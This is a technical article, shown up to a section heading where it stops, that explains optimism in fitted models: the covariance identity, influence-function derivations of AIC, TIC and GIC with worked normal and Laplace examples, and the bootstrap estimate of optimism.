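# Analytical and bootstrap corrections for optimism in fitted models

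## What is optimism in a fitted model, and what must a correction estimate?

Optimism is the expected amount by which a model's performance on the data used to fit it exceeds its performance on new data. It matters whenever someone wants to know how good a fitted model is, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. Scoring the model on its fitting data requires no extra data, but the score is usually too good. One remedy is to hold some data back for testing, which leaves less for fitting. The other is to fit on all the data and subtract an estimate of the optimism. That estimate can come from a formula derived from how the fit responds to small changes in the data, or from the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data. Such formulas for least squares regression go back to the 1960s, and the bootstrap dates from 1979.

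A model's performance on the data used to fit it is called apparent performance, or training performance. For an error measure, smaller is better, so optimism is the expected error on new data minus the expected apparent error. For a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data), larger is better, so optimism is the expected apparent log-likelihood minus the expected log-likelihood on new data.

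*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) uses a two-parameter logistic regression to predict from distance whether each of a professional football player's 100 field goal attempts succeeded. The model got 31 of the kicks wrong, an apparent error of 0.310, and Efron's formula estimated the optimism at 0.012. When the model was refitted to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. The optimism is larger with 20 kicks because two parameters can fit the noise in a smaller sample more closely.

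Optimism arises because the same data serve "both to construct and to evaluate" the rule, as Efron (1983) puts it in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*. Suppose we draw a second sample of the same size from the same source and fit the same kind of model to it. On the first sample, the first fit must do at least as well as the second, because it was selected to do best on that sample. But the first sample is new data for the second fit, so on average, apparent error cannot exceed error on new data. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, prove this result for procedures that minimise the average loss over a fixed class of models. The result gives the sign of the optimism but not its size.

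### The covariance identity

For squared error there is an exact expression for the size. Write $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ observed responses, $\hat y_i$ for the model's fitted value there, and $\tilde y_i$ for a fresh response at the same input, independent of the data. The contribution of point $i$ to the optimism is

$$E(\tilde y_i-\hat y_i)^2 - E(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 .$$

Expand both squares. The terms $\tilde y_i^2$ and $y_i^2$ have the same expectation and cancel, and so do the two copies of $\hat y_i^2$. That leaves $2E[y_i\hat y_i]-2E[\tilde y_i\hat y_i]$. The fresh response played no part in the fit, so the second expectation splits into $E[y_i]\,E[\hat y_i]$, and the whole expression is twice a covariance. Averaging over the points gives

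$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, describe this as a sum of "self-influence" terms. Each covariance measures how much a response influences its own prediction. If the model ignored the data, every covariance would be zero, and so would the optimism. If it reproduced every response exactly, each covariance would equal the noise variance, and the optimism would be twice that variance. Efron's 1986 article extends the identity to misclassification and some other measures of error. An estimate of optimism based on these covariances is called a covariance penalty, though estimating the covariances from a single sample requires some model of the noise.

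The sum is easy to compute for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares. The fitted values are the responses multiplied by a matrix $M$ that depends only on the inputs. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=\sigma^2M_{ii}$. The diagonal of $M$ adds up to the number of parameters $p$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2p/n$.

For a linear model with 10 parameters, 100 observations and noise variance 1, the optimism is $2\times10/100=0.2$. A correct model whose parameters were already known would have an expected squared error of 1, from the noise alone. Fitting the 10 parameters absorbs a tenth of the noise in the sample, which lowers the expected training error to 0.9. The absorbed noise also distorts the model's predictions, which raises the expected error on new responses at the same inputs to 1.1. If the true relationship is not linear, both errors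 increase by the same amount and the gap stays at 0.2.

### Which new data, and which model?

"New data" has been doing some quiet work here. The identity concerns new responses at the old inputs, as when an experimenter repeats a designed experiment at the same 100 settings. Most predictions are for cases whose inputs are new as well. Rosset and Tibshirani argue that this second setting is the more realistic one for prediction, and they work out the difference. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, the optimism at new inputs is

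$$\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\left(2+\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}\right).$$

In the running example that comes to about 0.212 instead of 0.2, which hardly matters. With 50 parameters it matters a great deal:

| Expected squared error (100 observations, noise variance 1) | 10 parameters | 50 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| On the fitting data | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| On new responses at the same inputs | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| On new responses at new inputs | 1.11 | 2.02 |
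| Optimism, same inputs | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Optimism, new inputs | 0.21 | 1.52 |

The same-inputs correction would miss a third of the 50-parameter model's optimism on new cases. A wrong model can increase this shortfall, because the misfit itself can be larger at new inputs than at the old ones, and the covariances don't capture that difference. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that least squares never has a smaller expected error at new inputs than at the same inputs. They also show that ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, can reverse this ordering when the shrinkage is heavy.

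A second ambiguity is which model the performance belongs to. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, write $\Psi(P,Q)$ for the performance, under a distribution $Q$, of the model that the fitting procedure produces from a distribution $P$. Let $P_0$ be the population and $P_n$ the observed sample. Apparent performance is $\Psi(P_n,P_n)$. The performance of this particular fitted model on new data is $\Psi(P_n,P_0)$, which matters to a hospital about to use one risk score. The average of $\Psi(P_n,P_0)$ over all possible samples is the typical performance of the fitting procedure, which matters to a researcher comparing methods of building risk scores.

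Optimism is an expectation, so it averages over samples too. Efron's 1983 article treats the gap between true and apparent error in a given sample as a random variable and estimates its mean, which is the optimism. In the running example, with normal noise, the apparent error has a standard deviation of about 0.13 across samples, and the fitted model's true error at the same inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.045. The gap averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the apparent error understates the true error by 0.4 in some samples and by almost nothing in others.

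In linear regression, a correction can't tell these samples apart. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares with normal noise of constant variance, the usual estimates of prediction error are statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the inputs. The true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, while the estimates depend only on the residuals (the differences between responses and fitted values), which are independent of the coefficients by classical theory. The result covers covariance penalties, the bootstrap and cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest). An estimate from a different set of responses at the same inputs would therefore be just as good for judging the fitted model as one from the actual responses.

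Suppose the 100 observations happen to give an apparent error of 0.75 instead of the expected 0.9. Adding the known optimism of 0.2 gives 0.95. But the expected true error of the fit is still 1.1, because a low apparent error carries no information about the coefficients. The real gap for this sample is therefore likely to be around 0.35, so the correction is too small. If the analyst must also estimate the noise variance from the same residuals, the estimate falls to $75/90\approx0.83$ and the correction shrinks to 0.17, when it should have grown to match the larger gap.

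Efron's simulations show the same pattern outside linear regression. In the 1983 article, over 100 trials of a two-group classification problem with 14 cases each, the gap averaged 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.113, and the bootstrap estimates of the gap had a correlation of −0.64 with its actual values. In the 1986 experiment, with logistic regression on 20 cases, the formula's estimates were nearly right on average but had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual gaps. Efron's *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) reports a similar result for whole error rates. Over 100 simulated data sets of 200 patients, the cross-validated error tended to fall as the true error rose.

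How much this matters depends on the ratio of parameters to data. In the running example, the corrected error estimates the average performance slightly better than it estimates this model's performance, with mean squared errors of 0.018 and 0.020. Bates and colleagues show that the difference becomes negligible, relative to the other uncertainty, when the number of parameters stays fixed and the sample grows, but persists when the two grow together. A correction can therefore only aim to estimate the expected optimism for a stated kind of new data. A good correction removes the bias from the apparent performance but leaves the random variation from sampling, which confidence intervals have to allow for.

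### From one sample to an expectation

The expected optimism is an average over hypothetical samples, but the analyst has only one sample. To estimate that average, it helps to treat a fitted model as a function of its data, which requires a few definitions.

A statistical functional is a rule that takes a data distribution and returns an estimate. Chen (2017), in *Introduction to the Bootstrap Theory*, uses the mean as the first example. The functional $T$ returns the population mean when the distribution $F$ is the population, and the sample mean when $F$ is the observed sample with weight $1/n$ on each observation. Fitting a model by minimising an average loss works the same way. The functional returns the parameters with the smallest average loss under $F$, and fitting applies it to the observed sample.

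The influence function of such a functional is the derivative of the estimate with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight moves from the whole distribution onto the point $x$. For the mean $m$, the new value is $(1-\varepsilon)m+\varepsilon x$, so the influence function is $x-m$. The observations 1, 2, 3 and 10 have mean 4, so the influence of the last point is 6, and shifting one per cent of the weight onto it raises the mean by 0.06, to 4.06. The derivative gives this change exactly because the mean is a linear functional. For most fitted models, it gives an approximation that is good for small shifts.

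Two matrices matter when the fit minimises an average loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how tightly the data constrain the parameters. The gradient covariance $J$ is the average outer product of the loss gradients of single examples (the outer product of a vector with itself is the matrix of all products of pairs of its entries). The gradients average to zero at the minimum, so $J$ measures how much they vary between examples.

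Van der Vaart (1998), in the textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method*, derives the influence function of any estimator that solves an equation. For a minimised loss, it is $-H^{-1}g(x)$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss at the data point $x$. The mean $m$ is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The gradient at the minimum is $m-x$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives $x-m$, as before. The gradient covariance here is the variance of the data, which is 12.5 for the four numbers above.

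To make a bootstrap sample, the analyst draws with replacement from the observed data until the sample is as large as the original. From 1, 2, 3 and 10, the analyst might draw 2, 2, 10 and 1, which have a mean of 3.75. Some observations appear more than once and others drop out, so each bootstrap sample in effect reweights the original data.

These pieces give two ways to estimate the expected optimism. The first is to expand the functional. For a smooth enough fit, the difference between the estimate from a sample and its population value is roughly the average of the influence functions at the observed points. Substituting this approximation into the definition of optimism and taking the expectation analytically gives a formula in $H$ and $J$. The information criteria AIC, TIC and GIC all use corrections of this kind. The second is to simulate the refitting. The analyst treats the observed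 sample as the population, draws bootstrap samples from it, refits the model to each, and averages how much better each refit scores on its own bootstrap sample than on the original data.

*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* compares the same two approaches on an older problem, the standard error of a correlation. For 15 law schools, the correlation between entrants' average grades and admission test scores was 0.776. Dr. Jones, a fictional statistician of the 1940s, looks up or derives a six-term formula from a first-order expansion, works through it on a mechanical calculator and estimates the standard error as 0.124. Two thousand bootstrap samples give 0.138 without any derivation. Any estimate other than the correlation would need a new formula, whereas the bootstrap would need only another two thousand refits. These are easy for 15 pairs of numbers but can be infeasible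 for a large model.

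## How does an influence function become a formula for optimism?

In 1996 the statisticians Sadanori Konishi and Genshiro Kitagawa derived a formula for optimism, as Dr. Jones did for the correlation, but theirs covers all smooth functionals. An analyst with a new estimator needs only its influence function to calculate the correction. *Bias and variance reduction techniques for bootstrap information criteria* (Kitagawa and Konishi, 2009) restates the result and sets out the expansion behind it.

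Their measure of performance is the log-likelihood, written $\ell(x,\theta)$ for a single observation $x$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. Its average over the $n$ observations is $\hat L(\theta)$, and its expectation for a new observation from the population $F$ is $L(\theta)$. A larger $L$ means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from $F$.

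The fitted parameters are $\hat\theta=T(\hat F)$, where $\hat F$ is the observed sample. Applying $T$ to the whole population $F$ gives $\theta^*=T(F)$, which the estimate approaches as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood chooses $\hat\theta$ to maximize $\hat L$, so $\theta^*$ maximizes $L$. The optimism per observation is the expectation of $\hat L(\hat\theta)-L(\hat\theta)$.

### Splitting the gap

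Adding and subtracting the log-likelihoods at $\theta^*$ splits the gap into three parts:

$$\hat L(\hat\theta)-L(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\hat L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\theta^*)}_{\text{fitting gain}}+\underbrace{\hat L(\theta^*)-L(\theta^*)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{L(\theta^*)-L(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation loss}}$$

The fitting gain is how much tuning the parameters to the sample improves the fit on that sample. The estimation loss is how much the same tuning worsens the fit on the population. For maximum likelihood, neither can be negative.

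The sampling noise comes from comparing the sample with the population at a parameter value that doesn't depend on the sample, so its expectation is zero. It adds nothing to the optimism, although it is often the largest term in any one sample. For 100 normal observations, the total log-likelihood at the true parameters has a standard deviation of about 7, whereas the optimism from fitting a mean and a variance is about 2. If two candidate models both contain the true distribution, the noise is the same for both and cancels when they are compared.

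That leaves the expected fitting gain and the expected estimation loss. Both depend on how far $\hat\theta$ strays from $\theta^*$, and in which direction.

### Expanding the estimator

An ordinary Taylor series approximates a function near a point by its derivatives there. A functional has a similar series, in which the influence function $\varphi$ is the first derivative:

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx\frac1n\sum_{i}\varphi(x_i)+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\varphi_2(x_i,x_j).$$

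The second derivative $\varphi_2(x,y)$ measures how the influence of $x$ changes when some weight moves onto $y$. Over the population, $\varphi$ averages to zero, and $\varphi_2$ averages to zero over either argument with the other held fixed.

These averages give the mean and the spread of the estimate. The single sum has mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the expectation of $\varphi(X)\varphi(X)^\top$. In the double sum, each term with $i\neq j$ has expectation zero because the two observations are independent. The remaining $n$ terms, with $i=j$, give the estimate a bias of $a/n$, where $a$ is half the expectation of $\varphi_2(X,X)$.

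For example, the variance functional of a population with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has second derivative $-2(x-m)(y-m)$. Its expectation at $x=y$ is $-2\sigma^2$, so $a=-\sigma^2$, and the expected sample variance is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2/n$. This formula is exact, and it is the usual reason for dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

### Which terms cancel

The next step is to expand the log-likelihood around $\theta^*$. Let $s(x)$ be the gradient of $\ell(x,\theta)$ with respect to the parameters at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call it the score, and it is minus the loss gradient $g(x)$ if the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Let $\nu$ be its population average, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the average loss. On the population,

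$$L(\hat\theta)\approx L(\theta^*)+(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\nu-\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

The linear term has expectation $a^\top\nu/n$, and the quadratic term has expectation $-\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/n$, where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both enter the estimation loss with their signs reversed, because that loss is $L(\theta^*)-L(\hat\theta)$.

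The expansion of $\hat L$ on the sample looks the same, with the average score of the $n$ observations in place of $\nu$. This substitution is where the optimism comes from, because the average score now depends on the same observations as $\hat\theta$. Multiplying the leading term of $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ by the average score gives

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j\varphi(x_i)^\top s(x_j).$$

If $i$ and $j$ differ, the two factors are independent, and the expectation is zero because $\varphi$ averages to zero. The $n$ terms with $i=j$ survive and contribute $E[\varphi(X)^\top s(X)]/n$. The bias and curvature terms are the same as on the population, up to smaller terms, so they cancel when the parts are added:

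| Expected contribution, multiplied by $n$ | Fitting gain | Estimation loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of an observation times its own score | $E[\varphi^\top s]$ | $0$ | $E[\varphi^\top s]$ |
| Bias of the estimate times the mean score | $a^\top\nu$ | $-a^\top\nu$ | $0$ |
| Curvature times the variance of the estimate | $-\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ | $+\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ | $0$ |

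The result is

$$\text{optimism per observation}\approx\frac1n\,E\big[\varphi(X)^\top s(X)\big].$$

Including an observation $x_i$ in the sample shifts the parameter estimates by about $\varphi(x_i)/n$, and $s(x_i)$ is the rate at which the log-likelihood of $x_i$ changes with the parameters. Their product is roughly how much including $x_i$ improves its own log-likelihood. A new observation gets no such improvement because it did not affect the fit. The covariance identity for squared error expresses the same self-influence exactly, but it applies to only a few measures of error. The formula here is approximate and covers any smooth log-likelihood.

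The second derivative $\varphi_2$ has disappeared from the result, although it was needed to show that the estimator's bias doesn't matter at this order. To apply the formula, the analyst puts the sample in place of the population. The generalized information criterion of Konishi and Kitagawa (GIC) is

$$\mathrm{GIC}=-2\sum_i\ell(x_i,\hat\theta)+\frac2n\sum_i\hat\varphi(x_i)^\top\hat s(x_i),$$

where the hats mean that the influence function and the score come from the sample and the fitted parameters. The factor of $-2$ is a convention, and the model with the smallest value wins.

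The influence function depends on the criterion used to fit the model, and the score depends on the criterion used to judge it. These criteria can differ, as when an analyst fits by penalised likelihood but wants to know the plain log-likelihood on new data. *Iterative Bias Correction of the Cross-Validation Criterion* (Yanagihara and Fujisawa, 2008) therefore defines one discrepancy for fitting and another for evaluation.

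### Maximum likelihood and the parameter count

For maximum likelihood, fitting and evaluation use the same function. The influence function is $-H^{-1}g(x)$, which is $H^{-1}s(x)$ in terms of the score. Substituting it gives

$$E\big[s(X)^\top H^{-1}s(X)\big]=\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J),$$

because the expected outer product of the score is the gradient covariance $J$. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, uses this trace:

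$$\mathrm{TIC}=-2\sum_i\ell(x_i,\hat\theta)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat H^{-1}\hat J).$$

(Kitagawa and Konishi write $J$ for the Hessian and $I$ for the gradient covariance, so the letters need care when comparing sources.)

The mean score $\nu$ is zero at the best parameters, and the covariance of the estimate is $\Sigma=H^{-1}JH^{-1}$. The fitting gain and the estimation loss therefore have the same expectation, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)/n$. Half of the optimism arises because the fitted parameters do better than the best parameters on the sample, and half because they do worse on the population. In the linear regression with 10 parameters, fitting likewise lowered the expected training error by as much as it raised the error on new responses.

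The trace simplifies further if the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true distribution is one of those in the model. The densities $f(x|\theta)$ integrate to 1 for every $\theta$, so the derivatives of the integral are zero. Differentiating twice gives

$$\int\frac{\partial^2\log f}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\,f\,dx+\int\frac{\partial\log f}{\partial\theta}\frac{\partial\log f}{\partial\theta^\top}\,f\,dx=0.$$

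If the data come from $f(x|\theta^*)$, the first integral at $\theta^*$ is $-H$ and the second is $J$, so $J=H$. Then $H^{-1}J$ is the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of parameters $p$. This gives Akaike's information criterion (AIC), published in 1973:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\sum_i\ell(x_i,\hat\theta)+2p.$$

In the regression example with 10 parameters, 100 observations and known noise variance 1, the optimism of the log-likelihood is $10/100=0.1$ per observation. The log-likelihood of a response is minus half its squared error plus a constant, so the optimism in squared error is twice as large, 0.2, as before.

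AIC needs no matrices, and its correction doesn't vary from sample to sample. TIC allows for a wrong model, but the analyst has to estimate two $p\times p$ matrices and invert one of them. *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* (Shibata, 1989) treats the choice between them as a choice of how to estimate the trace. An analyst who expects the model to be correct or very nearly so can use $p$. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the trace from the data.

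### Penalised and robust estimators

A penalty changes the influence function but leaves the score alone. Suppose the analyst maximises $\hat L(\theta)-\lambda k(\theta)$, where the penalty $k$ discourages large parameters and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\theta^*$ the average score no longer vanishes, because it has to balance the gradient of the penalty. The influence function becomes

$$\varphi(x)=(H+\lambda K)^{-1}\big(s(x)-\nu\big),$$

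where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $k$. The expected product with the score is $\mathrm{tr}\{(H+\lambda K)^{-1}C\}$, where $C=J-\nu\nu^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the score. The penalty adds curvature, so each observation pulls the parameters less.

The simplest case is a normal model with unknown mean $\theta$, known variance 1, and the penalty $\tfrac12\theta^2$ weighted by $\lambda$. The estimate is the sample mean divided by $1+\lambda$. If the data have mean $m$ and variance 1, the influence function is $(x-m)/(1+\lambda)$, and its expected product with the score is $1/(1+\lambda)$. This product is the effective number of parameters, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate is half the sample mean and counts as half a parameter.

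With the penalty, the three-part split is no longer symmetric. Multiplied by $n$, the expected fitting gain is 0.375 and the estimation loss is 0.125, compared with 0.5 each without the penalty. Doubling the estimation loss gives the optimism for maximum likelihood, but would understate it here.

In 1989, Shibata derived a criterion of this kind for penalised likelihood, called it the regularization information criterion, and used it to choose both the model and the penalty weight. In an example with 100 simulated points, AIC and TIC both chose a polynomial of order 5, while the new criterion chose order 4 with a penalty weight of 0.003. Shibata thought order 4 was still too high, but that the penalty compensated for the excess. *Generalized information criterion for model selection in penalized graphical models* (2014) applies GIC to models of the dependencies among many variables. Here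 too, the correction shrinks as the penalty grows, while AIC's correction stays too large.

GIC also covers estimators that don't maximise any likelihood. Suppose the model is correctly specified and the estimator is consistent, in the sense that $T(F_\theta)=\theta$ when the population $F_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$E\big[\varphi(X)s(X)^\top\big]=\text{identity matrix}.$$

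The trace is again $p$, so AIC's parameter count holds at first order for any smooth, consistent estimator of a correct model, including inefficient ones.

The median, for example, has influence function $+1/(2f(m))$ for observations above the median $m$ and $-1/(2f(m))$ for those below, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at $m$. When an analyst uses the median as the centre of a normal model and the data are normal, the expected product of its influence function and the score is exactly 1, the same as for the mean. Kitagawa and Konishi fitted the normal model using the median and a similar robust measure of spread, and their bootstrap estimates of the total optimism also came close to 2 in large samples.

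When the model is wrong, the optimism depends on the choice of estimator. Suppose the model is normal but the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. The median then contributes ½ to the optimism, whereas the mean still contributes 1. The median responds less to the extreme observations, which have the largest scores under the normal model.

### The normal model with unknown mean and variance

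For the normal model fitted by maximum likelihood, every quantity has an explicit form. The estimates are the sample mean and the sample variance with divisor $n$. The influence function of the mean is $x-m$, as before. For the variance, moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight onto $x$ changes $\sigma^2$ to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(x-m)^2.$$

Differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ gives its influence function, $(x-m)^2-\sigma^2$. The scores come from differentiating the normal log-density, $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-(x-m)^2/(2\sigma^2)$:

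| Parameter | Influence function | Score | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $m$ | $x-m$ | $\dfrac{x-m}{\sigma^2}$ | $1$ |
| Variance $\sigma^2$ | $(x-m)^2-\sigma^2$ | $\dfrac{(x-m)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^4}$ | $\dfrac12\left(\dfrac{\mu_4}{\sigma^4}-1\right)$ |

Here $\mu_4$ is the fourth central moment, the expectation of $(X-m)^4$. The two products add up to

$$b_1=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\mu_4}{\sigma^4}\right),$$

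which is the first-order estimate of the total optimism. Dividing by $n$ gives the optimism per observation.

For normal data, $\mu_4/\sigma^4=3$ and $b_1=2$, the number of parameters. For Laplace data, the ratio is 6 and $b_1=3.5$. The mean contributes 1 in both cases, but the contribution of the variance rises from 1 to 2.5 because an extreme observation greatly increases the fitted variance and also has the largest gain in log-likelihood when the variance increases. Data with lighter tails than the normal have less optimism than AIC allows for. For a uniform distribution, the ratio is 1.8 and $b_1=1.4$.

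Shibata uses the same model to show that TIC accounts for departures from normality and AIC does not. In a regression model that assumes normal errors, each coefficient takes the place of the mean and contributes 1, provided that the actual errors have mean zero and constant variance. The contribution of the error variance still depends on the fourth moment. For Laplace errors, AIC is therefore off by the same 1.5 whether the regression has one coefficient or twenty.

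For the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, the variance is 12.5 and the fourth central moment is 348.5. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is therefore 2.23, and the estimated $b_1$ is 1.62. This estimate is the average of the products for the four observations, which are 0.76, 0.55, 0.50 and 4.65. The observation 10 contributes 72 per cent of the correction, so TIC's estimate can change a lot from one small sample to the next.

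### The second-order terms

The expansion stopped at terms of order $1/n$. Continuing it gives

$$\text{total optimism}=b_1+\frac{b_2}{n}+\cdots,$$

where $b_2$ collects the contributions of higher derivatives of the log-likelihood and the functional. For normal data, the exact total is $2n/(n-3)$, which expands to $2+6/n+18/n^2$ and so on. So $b_2$ is 6, and with 100 observations the optimism is about 2.06 instead of 2.

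A separate error arises because the analyst doesn't know $b_1$. It depends on the population's fourth moment, and the analyst has to use the sample's. For normal data, the expected value of the sample ratio is $3(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 2.77 for 25 observations instead of 3. The estimate of $b_1$ then averages 1.88 instead of 2. Write $\Delta b_1/n$ for the leading term of this plug-in bias. Subtracting the estimated $b_1$ from the total log-likelihood leaves part of the optimism uncorrected, and to this order the shortfall is

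$$\frac{b_2-\Delta b_1}{n}.$$

For the normal model, Kitagawa and Konishi express both terms through the moments of the data. The shortfall simplifies to $\tfrac12(\mu_4/\sigma^4+\mu_6/\sigma^6)/n$, where $\mu_6$ is the sixth central moment. Their formulas give these values:

| Normal model fitted to | Normal data | Laplace data | Uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order term $b_1$ | 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
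| Second-order term $b_2$ | 6 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Plug-in bias $\Delta b_1$ | −3 | −42 | +1.3 |
| Shortfall times $n$, $b_2-\Delta b_1$ | 9 | 48 | 2.8 |

Normal and Laplace data have the same second-order term, but the plug-in bias is fourteen times as large for Laplace data. Much of a heavy-tailed distribution's fourth moment comes from rare extreme values. Most samples contain too few of these values, and when one does appear, it also inflates the sample variance in the denominator.

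For 100 Laplace observations, the expansion gives a total optimism of $3.5+0.06=3.56$ and an average TIC correction of $3.5-0.42=3.08$, which is 0.48 too small. Adding only the second-order term would recover 0.06 of that shortfall, which is why Kitagawa and Konishi consider it meaningless to correct for $b_2$ alone in this case. AIC subtracts 2, which is 1.56 too small.

For 100 normal observations, AIC does slightly better than TIC. It has no plug-in bias, so it falls short by 0.06, while TIC falls short by 0.09. AIC also has no sampling variance. Using the general formula when the model is correct therefore loses some accuracy, but far less than using AIC on Laplace data does.

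In principle, an analyst could also estimate $b_2-\Delta b_1$ from the data and subtract it. For the normal model this requires the sixth moment, which depends even more on rare values than the fourth. Yanagihara and Fujisawa warn that such higher-order quantities are hard to estimate well even from fairly large samples. Higher-order corrections also require a new derivation for each model, whereas the first-order formula requires only the influence function and the score.

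### What the derivation requires

The derivation relies on these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one population, so that the products for different observations average to zero.
- The functional and the log-likelihood are smooth enough for both expansions.
- The optimum is unique, at least within the region where the fit can end up, so that the estimate stays close to one $\theta^*$.
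- The Hessian is invertible there, since the influence function contains its inverse.
- The number of parameters stays fixed while $n$ grows, and $n$ is large enough for the terms of order $1/n^2$ to be negligible.

Golden, Nandy and Patel (2019), in *Cross-Validation Nonparametric Bootstrap Study*, give a checkable version of these conditions for fits that minimise any smooth average loss. The loss must have continuous second derivatives, finite expectations, and a positive definite Hessian and gradient covariance at the minimum. Other minima may exist if they lie outside a bounded region to which the fit is confined. Under these conditions, the same three-part split gives $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)/n$ as the optimism, a result they credit to Linhart and Volkers (1984).

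TIC can overestimate the optimism when observations are independent but differ in distribution. Shibata considers this case, which includes responses measured at inputs fixed by an experimenter. If the model is wrong, the score at a given input can have a non-zero mean, even though these means cancel across the inputs. The average outer product of the scores then includes the systematic misfit as well as the noise, which makes the trace too large. Shibata regards this as an error in the safer direction, since it penalises badly fitting models more. The misfit does belong in the correction when the inputs are random draws and the new data will have new inputs.

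The original derivation of GIC assumes that the functional is smooth, with two derivatives in a strong technical sense. *A generalized information criterion for high-dimensional PCA rank selection* (2020) proves the correction for choosing how many directions to keep in principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few directions. It arrives at the same expression, so the formula can remain valid where the general theorem is awkward to apply.

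Penalties with a corner at zero are harder to handle because they have no derivative there. The lasso, for example, penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. *Adaptive bridge regression modeling with model selection criteria* (2012) differentiates only with respect to the coefficients that remain non-zero. This treats the set of non-zero coefficients as given, although it depends on the data. *On the Consistency of the Bias Correction Term of the AIC* (2016) instead uses the limiting distribution of the penalised estimate, and notes that a consistent estimate of the correction is difficult to derive for lasso-type penalties.

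A loss with corners can still have a smooth average over the population. The analyst can't get the Hessian of that average by averaging second derivatives over the sample and has to derive its form separately, as *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) does for one such loss.

The Hessian is not invertible when different parameter values describe the same model. Suppose we write the mean of a normal distribution as $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the mean unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. AIC would count two parameters for the mean, but together they add only as much optimism as one. Neural networks have many such redundancies.

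How large $n$ must be depends on the number of parameters. For the normal model, AIC puts the total optimism at 2. With normal data, the exact value is 2.27 for 25 observations and 8 for 4. In the linear regressions with 100 observations and known noise variance, the first-order formula gives the same-inputs optimism. At new inputs, this is nearly right for 10 parameters but misses a third of the optimism for 50. The neglected part is about $p/(2(n-p))$ times the first-order value, so adding data doesn't remove it if the number of parameters grows in proportion.

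## How does the bootstrap estimate optimism without a formula?

With the observed sample in place of the population, the bootstrap estimate of optimism takes six steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the observed data.
2. Refit the model to it, using the same procedure as for the original fit.
3. Score the refit on its own bootstrap sample. This is its apparent performance.
4. Score the same refit on the original data, which stand in for new data.
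5. Take the difference between the two scores, counting it as positive when the score on the bootstrap sample is better.
6. Repeat these steps $B$ times and average the differences. Subtract the average from the apparent performance of the original fit, or add it if performance is an error.

Suppose we predict the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10 by their mean, 4. The apparent mean squared error is 12.5. The bootstrap sample 2, 2, 10, 1 has a mean of 3.75, which gives a mean squared error of 13.19 on the bootstrap sample and 12.56 on the original data. Subtracting the first error from the second gives an optimism of −0.63 for this draw. A single draw can have the wrong sign, but the average over all 256 possible draws is 6.25, which raises the error estimate from 12.5 to 18.75.

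Efron applied this method to misclassification rates in 1983, and wrote the difference for one draw as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-h_i}{n}\,Q_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the refit's error on observation $i$ and $h_i$ is the number of times that observation appears in the bootstrap sample. In the draw above, the 3 is absent and counts positively, the 2 appears twice and counts negatively, and the 1 and the 10 appear once and drop out. The bootstrap therefore compares the errors on observations that are missing from the fitting data with the errors on observations that are over-represented there. This is the self-influence of the covariance identity again, but the analyst measures it by actually adding and removing observations.

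### From error rates to any measure of performance

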